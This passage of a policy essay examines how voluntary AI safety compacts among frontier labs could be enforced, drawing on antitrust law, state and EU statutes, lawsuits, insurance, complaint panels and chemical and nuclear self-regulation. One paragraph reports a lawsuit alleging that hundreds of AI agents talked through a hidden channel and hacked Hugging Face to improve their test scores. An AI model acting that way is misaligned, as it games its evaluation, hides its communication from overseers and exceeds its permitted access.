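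An agreed pause carries the most antitrust risk, even if the motive is safety. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its rule against competing on price by telling the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Regulators have also acted against agreements on the pace of technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for jointly delaying pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

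Those carmakers held back safer products, whereas labs would be holding back more dangerous ones. A court might find that difference morally important, but the 1978 decision may not allow the court to consider it.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and triple damages. Their complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) summarises the alleged injury as worse value for people who pay for AI subscriptions. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and not only that several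 executives expressed support for the same idea on the same day.

In the essay at the centre of the suit, Dario Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for one. AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", apparently meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

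The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that almost none of the antitrust experts it consulted wanted Congress to write an exemption. Most preferred guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that labs have more room under existing law than the debate over a waiver implies.

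Neither a business review letter nor a president's signature stops private parties from suing. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggested that Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment might signal that federal enforcers would not challenge it, but the later "moat-digging" remark suggests the opposite. It is safer for a compact to set tests and publish results, and to let each lab, or a government with legal authority, decide whether to delay a model.

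### Laws that enforce voluntary promises

California's law on safety frameworks, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), includes a penalty that the labs' pledges lack. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union has the AI Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
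| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or departing from its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check them. It notes that Illinois has also followed California's example.

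An early dispute over SB 53 shows that wording matters even when there is a penalty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with "High" ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and said it would clarify the text. To collect a $1 million penalty, an attorney general would first have had to win an argument about what OpenAI meant.

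SB 53 does not cover the Joint Commitment directly, but a compact could require its members to copy their shared duties into the frameworks they publish under that law. Breaking the compact would then also break the framework, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty without new legislation. However, a $1 million penalty is small for a leading lab, and a lab could remove the duties by publishing a new framework and explaining why.

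The European fines are much larger. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue is $138 million for a company with revenue of $4.6 billion, and $12 billion for Google's parent company, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires, among other things, a safety framework and deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act's duties apply to all six. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Developers outside the code have to show compliance with the Act in some other way and can expect more questions.

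The Commission gave signatories a period of cooperation before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Claims in court

General law can also make a broken promise expensive. The FTC, for example, has often treated broken privacy promises as deception, though it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking promises about users' privacy, and Facebook accepted an order that served as a warning but required no payment. Eight years later, in 2019, after the FTC found that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue.

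This works best on specific statements. A lab that falsely announced it had hired an auditor would be taking a serious risk, while one that said it "believes" companies "should" have good controls would be much harder to catch. If a lab sells shares to the public, investors can also sue it over important false statements in its prospectus. Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

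A lab can be liable for negligence without having promised anything. The injured person has to show that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. A compact's standards could help show what reasonable care was, even in a case against a lab that never signed. But courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios.

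This gives companies a reason to keep their standards vague, since a precise one makes it easier to prove that they fell short. Thomas also points out that a company that causes a catastrophe will be unable to pay for it, so the threat of damages does little to discourage the worst risks. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed larger damages in cases that nearly became disasters, but Thomas objects that legislators or courts would first have to define a near miss.

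The first big test may be the lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI ran hacking tests without the filters meant to block dangerous cyber activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). About 1,200 AI agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to get data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI has said the case is "completely without merit".

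LASST is suing under California's law against hacking, so its case does not depend on any pledge. It also cites California's AB 316, which prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. The hacking law applies to people who "knowingly" gain access, so OpenAI may argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. It may also dispute whether LASST can sue, because Hugging Face, the victim, is not a party. LASST says the hack forced it to divert staff and money, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

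In its suit, LASST seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no damages. If the court grants the order, it could hold OpenAI in contempt and penalize it for a later break-in. The Joint Commitment includes much the same duty but no penalty for breaching it.

### Rewards for good conduct

Payoff rules can also reward members for keeping their promises. An insurer, for example, could charge less to labs that pass the compact's audits. Thomas writes that insurers in cybersecurity failed for decades to make their customers safer, partly because data on attacks was secret and soon went out of date. They eventually succeeded by insisting on basic precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login and prompt software updates. Insurers could probably make labs adopt basic precautions too, but they know less than the labs about new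 dangers.

Limits on insurance cover weaken the incentive further. Suppose a lab has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million and will set its premium accordingly. Halving the risk would save the lab about $500,000 a year in premiums. Nuclear plant insurers face the same problem, and the American government provides additional cover above theirs.

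The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a larger reward in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify labs that met them. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. A lab that broke the rules could lose its certificate, and a body that tolerated bad conduct could lose its licence. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which might benefit from such a scheme.

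The proposal makes expulsion a serious penalty, which it is not in today's compacts. If certification saved a lab $200 million a year in claims, losing it would cost the lab that much each year it stayed outside. But certification saves a lab this money only if courts would otherwise make it pay for its customers' misuse, which is uncertain.

People injured with the help of a certified lab's model would also bear a cost, because they could not recover damages from the lab and the person who misused the model may have no money. The lab would have less reason to take precautions that the certifier had not thought of. Competing certifiers might be lenient to attract customers. In the version that Thomas discusses, leniency threatens every member, because the whole body can lose its licence over one lab's failure. Thomas doubts that this threat would prevent leniency in bodies with few members,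 and argues that a lab unwilling to meet any standard could still stay out. Protecting certified labs only from punitive damages could reduce the harm, because victims could still recover their losses.

### Whether reputation is enough

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 has none of these penalties or rewards. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The signatories write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers of control, and they use "will" only where they promise to keep meeting. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" from such an agreement.

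David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defended the accord by arguing that existing security laws would punish negligent companies, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That would at least let an outsider learn of a breach before it caused harm.

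Concern for their reputation could still deter labs from some breaches. Labs sell to businesses that trust them with confidential data, and they compete for researchers who care about safety. They also need large outside investment. Martin cites an operating loss of $8 billion at Anthropic in 2025, and a company losing that much needs to keep its investors' confidence. But investors may worry more about the company falling behind than about a breach, and Martin's main objection is that the accord leaves this commercial pressure unchanged.

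Research on other companies suggests that a breach damages a company's reputation more when it harms investors or customers than when it harms outsiders. The economist Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues found that American firms caught misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much market value from damaged reputations as they did from all their legal penalties. When Karpoff and other colleagues studied firms that broke environmental laws, the fall in market value was about the same size as the legal penalties, which left little or nothing to attribute to reputation. Misled investors demand better terms next time and cheated customers leave, but people who live downstream of a factory usually have no business to take elsewhere. By the same logic, a lab that leaked its customers' data would probably suffer heavily, while one that skipped a test for help with biological weapons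 might lose very little until somebody used the model to make such a weapon.

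## How disputes are settled

Before a compact can penalise a lab, somebody has to decide that the lab broke a rule. The public disputes so far have mostly been about what the rule meant.

Ostrom's sixth design principle is to have a quick, cheap and local way to resolve conflicts, because even simple rules cause arguments about what counts as following them. Her example was a rule that every irrigator must send one person for one day to help clean the canals. One family might send a small child, and another a strong adult who goes home after four hours. Unless somebody can decide whether that counts, the families who did a full day's work will feel cheated and may do less next year. None of the labs' compacts names anyone to settle such questions. A court would be slow and expensive, and would often have no contract to interpret.

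### Accusations that nobody could rule on

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Within weeks, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the White House and at Seoul. Google published a short card 22 days after the release and details of specific tests on 28 April. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a "troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

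PauseAI, the activist group behind the letter, set out its case in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The case relies on two clauses of the Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Clause I requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and says the company should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Clause VIII requires it to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of clause I and the letter of clause VIII.

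Google answered that it was keeping its commitments. In April its head of product for Gemini had said that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental", and that the company had run its safety tests. Google had by then already offered the model to all its free users. In August Google told TIME that Britain's AI Security Institute and several outside firms had received the model, but that the institute got it only after the release.

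A panel could have settled most of this within weeks. The late model card missed no deadline, because the Seoul text sets none. The text doesn't define "deploy" either, but giving a model to hundreds of millions of people seems to qualify. The charge under clause VIII is the strongest, since Google did not answer reporters' April questions about the institute until August. But that clause doesn't say when or to whom a company must explain itself. The dispute ended with an accusation and a denial, so the next company to release an "experimental" model could not know which reading would apply.

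There was also no requirement to treat similar cases alike. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 when the letter appeared. The director of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

Another dispute in 2025 was about which models the pledges cover. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition partly supports OpenAI's position, because it covers only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Read literally, it would exempt a lab's most widely used model whenever the lab or a rival had a better one.

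The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards also involved a factual dispute over whether the model could work alone for long periods. OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous", but even on its own reading, the model was exempt from the safeguards only if it lacked this ability. OpenAI said the model did lack it, citing indirect tests and its staff's judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, because a weaker predecessor already led rankings for autonomous work.

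On that evidence, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI wins if the accuser must prove that the model could work alone, and loses if the lab must prove that it could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Britain's drug industry complaints body

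Some industries have people whose job is to settle disputes over their rules. In 1993 the British drug industry's trade association set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to apply its code on how companies promote prescription drugs. A panel of PMCPA staff rules on complaints, and either side can go to an appeal board. The government's medicines regulator can still enforce the law on advertising.

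*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) examined the PMCPA's records for 2004 to 2012. The PMCPA received 933 complaints and found breaches in 597 cases, more than one a week. It treated 100 of those cases as particularly serious. About half of the individual breaches concerned companies' information and claims about their drugs.

| Who complained | Complaints | Share |
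|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other health professionals | 370 | 40% |
| Drug companies | 243 | 26% |
| Other individuals, including companies' own staff | 192 | 21% |
| Other bodies, and cases the PMCPA took up after press criticism, a company's confession or a broken promise | 119 | 13% |
| The medicines regulator | 7 | 0.8% |
| The PMCPA's own monitoring | 2 | 0.2% |

The last line is the most worrying, because the PMCPA was supposed to monitor advertising routinely. In Sweden, where companies had to send their promotional material to a similar body, monitoring produced 47 per cent of complaints. The British system worked as well as it did because doctors see drug advertisements and can often tell when one is misleading. Hardly anybody outside a lab sees its internal tests, so a complaints body for labs would need auditors' findings as well as complaints.

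The charges looked too small to deter anyone. From 2009 to 2012 they averaged €765,000 a year across the industry, or 0.0051 per cent of sales. American drug companies spent about 9 per cent of sales on promotion. If British companies spent the same share, they paid roughly €1 in charges for every €1,800 they spent on promotion. The PMCPA describes the payments as administrative charges to cover its costs, and has called publicity its main sanction.

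Zetterqvist and colleagues conclude that self-regulation failed to deter misconduct. The number of breaches alone is weak evidence for this, since a body that finds more of them may be doing its job better. The repeat offences are more convincing. Across Britain and Sweden, seven companies committed more than ten serious breaches each. British companies also broke promises they had given after earlier rulings, which the PMCPA counted as 38 further breaches.

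PMCPA is busier now. Its *Annual Report 2025* records 262 complaints that year, of which 100 went ahead. PMCPA found at least one breach in 58 per cent of the cases it took up from 2024. A member pays £5,000 for each matter on which it accepts an adverse ruling and £13,000 for each one it appeals and loses. Companies or complainants appealed in 14 of the 119 cases from 2024 and at least partly succeeded in eight.

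A company can also leave the scheme during a case. In August 2026 the PMCPA (2026) proposed that companies stay liable for complaints that reached the PMCPA before they left. Drug companies that leave are still subject to the medicines regulator, but there might be no other body to enforce rules against a lab that left its compact.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Companies have sometimes accepted much stronger enforcement than the PMCPA's. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Auditors for Western buyers had visited factories in the building without checking its structure.

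Within weeks, clothing companies began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined. No law obliged them to sign, but the agreement was a contract with specific duties:

- Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their reports with a plan for repairs.
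- Each company had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs on time, and stop buying from any that still refused after warnings.
- Each company had to agree terms with its suppliers that made the repairs affordable.
- The companies paid for the programme according to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each.
- A committee with equal numbers of company and union members, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, had 21 days to decide a dispute. Either side could appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in a company's home country could enforce the award.

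By the autumn of 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, such as locked exits and overloaded floors. Repairs ran far behind schedule. In July and October 2016 the two union federations brought arbitration cases against two fashion companies at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the companies had failed to make their suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had not helped make the repairs affordable.

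The companies first argued that the cases could not proceed because the committee had not properly decided them. The arbitrators rejected this objection in September 2017. One company settled that December on confidential terms. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million went toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The arbitrators never ruled on whether either company had broken the Accord, and the public never learned the companies' names.

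When the first agreement expired in May 2018, the factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the initial inspections. No covered factory has collapsed as Rana Plaza did. But arbitration doesn't fully explain this progress. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies had refused to sign and formed their own Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It gave unions no comparable right to take the companies to arbitration, yet it reported 93 per cent of repairs complete by the end of 2018. Factories that only the government supervised had done far less. Both groups of foreign buyers published inspection results and cut off suppliers that would not make repairs, and this probably mattered more than the threat of a hearing in The Hague.

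The Accord also had gaps. Its engineers had not inspected boilers when one exploded in July 2017 at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, and killed 13 people. The labour scholar Mark Anner found that buyers were paying Bangladeshi factories about 13 per cent less in real terms than before the collapse, which made repairs harder to afford. Factory owners, who had no seat on the committee, resented a foreign body that could end their business. A factory that had lost its buyers sued, and in 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord's office to close. After a settlement, the office handed its inspections to a local council in June 2020. Factory owners have seats on that council. Many of the foreign companies signed a successor agreement in 2021 that kept arbitration.

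Under the Accord, unions could bring a case on behalf of the people who would die if a building collapsed, a feature the labs would find especially uncomfortable. In a compact made only of labs, all the parties to the contract are competitors. Civil society groups have already signed the Paris Call, and a binding compact could give such groups the right to bring a case.

### A procedure for labs

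A compact could model its contract on the Accord's and much of its procedure on the PMCPA's. The deadlines below are placeholders, counted in working days from the complaint.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint that names a clause and gives evidence | A member, auditor, employee or outsider | Day 0 |
| Screening | A case manager, who takes no part in the ruling | Day 3 |
| Reply, with the relevant records | The lab | Day 8 |
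| Report on the facts | An independent examiner with access to the lab | Day 15 |
| Ruling, with reasons | Three panel members who do not work for a lab | Day 20 |
| Appeal | Five different panel members | Day 35 |
| Publication | The panel | Two days after each ruling |

Outsiders need the right to complain because rivals rarely use theirs. Companies made only 243 of the 933 complaints that the PMCPA, which enforces the British drug industry's code, received over nine years. Of the 100 cases from 2025 that went ahead, only nine came from competitors' complaints. A lab that has cut corners itself may be reluctant to complain about a rival. A compact of labs should also not copy the British rule that companies must try to settle with each other before complaining, because the public never hears about breaches settled that way.

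Employees know the most about their company's conduct, but they also risk the most by complaining. The British records for 2004 to 2012 include 45 complaints from current or former industry staff, while the Swedish records include none. Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the British body keeps complainants' names confidential and the Swedish one normally does not. Confidentiality makes screening necessary, because anonymous complaints often contain too little information to pursue. In 2025 the PMCPA took forward 19 of the 65 complaints from people it could not contact.

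The panel would establish facts differently from the PMCPA. Under the December 2023 draft of the PMCPA's *Constitution and Procedure*, the PMCPA mostly judges what the two sides send it, and the complainant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities. That suits advertisements, which a complainant can attach to the complaint. But a complaint about a missing safeguard depends on records that only the lab has, so the complainant should have to show only a plausible case. The lab would then have to prove that it had complied. If the lab withheld a record, the panel could assume the record was damaging.

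To protect secrets, the examiner could read test results and computer logs on the lab's premises and give the panel a report without the details that would help a thief or a rival. The lab could ask for further cuts, but the panel would decide whether to make them. The published ruling would always name the lab, the clause and the outcome. Secrecy like that in the Bangladesh cases would be a mistake here, because a rich lab may fear publicity more than any fee.

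Panel members need technical knowledge, and many people with that knowledge are former lab employees. The PMCPA's draft bars panel members from cases about a former employer for at least three years. Under the same rule, a former OpenAI engineer could judge a case about Google, but might still be lenient if they hoped to return to the industry. Paying panel members from a common fund for a fixed term would help a little.

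Charges should discourage frivolous complaints from competitors without deterring other complainants. The PMCPA charges companies whose complaints fail, but never doctors or members of the public. A lab compact could do the same.

### When models change faster than rulings

Even a good panel may rule too late. Labs release new models every few months, while the PMCPA took an average of 52.2 weeks to complete complaints it received in 2024. In *2025 Annual Report*, its chief executive, Fell (2026), gives an average of 33.8 weeks for complaints from 2025, but this leaves out the slowest cases because it covers only the 77 completed by the end of June 2026. The Bangladesh cases took well over a year to settle. If an impatient lab values next quarter's profit at half of this quarter's, a fine after a year counts for only about 6 per cent of its size, while a fine after four weeks counts for about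 81 per cent, as the table shows.

A late ruling still has some use because the same clause will apply to the next model. If a panel had decided in the summer of 2025 that free public access counts as deployment, every signatory would have had to follow that reading from then on. For the model in dispute, though, the compact needs interim measures, which are orders that apply until the panel rules.

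The PMCPA's process has allowed for suspending material during an appeal since at least the period that Zetterqvist and colleagues studied. The panel must consider suspension in a serious case, or one that might endanger patients, but the PMCPA reports no suspensions for complaints received from 2022 to 2025. Sweden has a stronger default, under which a company must obey the first ruling unless the appeal committee decides otherwise.

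A lab panel could order the company to switch on the disputed safeguard while the case continues, which would interfere with competition less than withdrawing the model. Suppose the safeguard would cost the lab *C* until the ruling, going without it would cause harm *H* if the complaint is right, and the chance that the complaint is right is *p*. The order is worth making if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). With a cost of $10 million and a possible harm of $90 million, the chance must be above 10 per cent. The harm is the hardest figure to estimate, and a rival could exploit the low threshold by complaining just before a launch. The panel would need to see evidence before making an order, and a rival that complained in bad faith should pay the lab's costs.

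A case should continue even if the company corrects the fault quickly. The PMCPA considered dropping complaints about employees' personal social media posts if the company had the posts taken down within 48 hours. It decided against this for now, partly because a post has most of its effect in those 48 hours and because the threat of a published case would deter companies less. Similarly, a lab that adds a missing safeguard a week after launch has already benefited from launching early.

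Interim orders also come too late for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the weights. The panel would have to give its opinion on these models before release. Any lab could describe its model and planned safeguards and ask whether a clause required more. The PMCPA does something similar on a smaller scale, answering 161 queries about its code in 2025. An answer within five working days would fit into most launch schedules. The opinion would protect the lab from a later penalty only if the lab had disclosed all the relevant facts. The panel would publish it on the day of release so that others could challenge it.

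OpenAI could have used such a procedure to ask whether its framework required the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The panel could have interpreted the wording in five days, but it could not have established in that time whether the model could work alone for long periods. For that question, the compact could follow Anthropic's May 2025 approach and require the safeguards until the lab rules out that ability.

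## How chemical and nuclear firms policed themselves after disasters

American chemical makers and nuclear utilities each set up a self-regulation program after an accident at one company damaged the whole industry's reputation. The chemical makers' program was weak for most of its history. The utilities' program was strong, and the offshore oil industry later copied parts of it.

### A shared reputation

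In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's own polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so firms that had never had a serious leak lost the public's trust along with Union Carbide.

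The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett call this a reputation commons problem, because the firms in an industry share a reputation. Suppose an accident at any one of six equal firms costs each of them 100 in lost sales and stricter regulation, or 600 in total. A precaution that costs a firm 3 a year would lower its yearly chance of an accident from 2 to 1 per cent. This saves the industry an average of 6 a year but the firm only 1, so the firm won't pay for it. If a compact makes all six firms take the precaution, each pays 3 a year and avoids an average of 6 in losses.

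But a reputation, unlike the grass in a pasture, depends on what outsiders know. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing how the public sees them, without solving the underlying problem. Barnett and King later found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies' share prices less after the industry set up its compact. The compact could have had that effect even if it did nothing to reduce pollution.

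### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical makers launched the Responsible Care compact in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 management practices covering pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, the handling of products and relations with neighbours.

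Nearly all of these were loose choice rules. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it expelled nobody.

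Some scholars thought self-regulation might work without formal penalties. Executives from leading firms could embarrass laggards at industry meetings, managers could come to share higher standards, and companies could learn cheaper ways of cutting waste from one another. King and Lenox tested this with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighting 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. The program had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

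Responsible Care members polluted more than comparable firms to begin with, which fits the earlier account of adverse selection. They also improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study found no evidence that Responsible Care sped up improvement. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully advertise progress without evidence that the programme had contributed to it.

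Firms choose whether to join, which makes any such comparison difficult. The programme will look worse than it is if firms that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, and better if firms that were already cutting pollution join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

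The published study covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of progress. The method assumes that what a firm learns in one state doesn't help its plants in another. If it does, the bias would probably make membership look better than it was, so it is unlikely to explain the higher emissions.

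Responsible Care did better on accidents than on emissions. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions do neither. A voluntary program meant to protect a reputation may therefore work best against failures that people notice.

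### What outside certification changed

Outside researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because federal law had made the emissions data public. Their criticism had some effect. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business article that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had played a direct role in the programme's reform. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) covered the research that October, a Responsible Care official answered that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system.

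The programme also needed something new to offer because laws increasingly covered its activities. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the share covered by law rose from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002. Since 1996 companies had been able to invite peer reviews, but the reviewers did not measure emissions or look for legal violations. From 2005 the association required every member to hire an accredited outside auditor to visit its headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first audits and had to renew their certificates every three years.

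Two studies found that third-party certification had no detectable effect on average. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a modest effect, especially on serious accidents, which are rare.

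A possible explanation for the results is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working toward them, but no rule set a limit on its emissions. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the Joint Commitment's auditors will achieve little unless the labs also agree on what counts as passing.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

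On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to any government standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit.

Like Responsible Care, INPO is an industry body whose board consists mainly of chief executives. But its inspections are far more demanding. The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a model for the oil industry, and its report (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011, *Changing Business as Usual*) describes how the system worked in 2010:

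1. A team of about 20 inspects each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. They analyse the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write and discuss their report.
2. INPO grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1 and most others a 2. The utility must reply with a plan for fixing each problem.
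3. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and reveals every site's grade. Any chief executive with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO names only the plants that earned a 1.
4. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can look at the grades and charges lower premiums for better plants. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No utility had ever left.
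5. INPO meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, four times a year. If it finds serious problems at a plant, it tells the agency, which can order a shutdown.

The insurer is a clever part of the design because the utilities own it together, so each helps pay for damage at a badly run plant. Poor safety at one plant can therefore cost the other utilities money, on top of the vaguer harm to their shared reputation.

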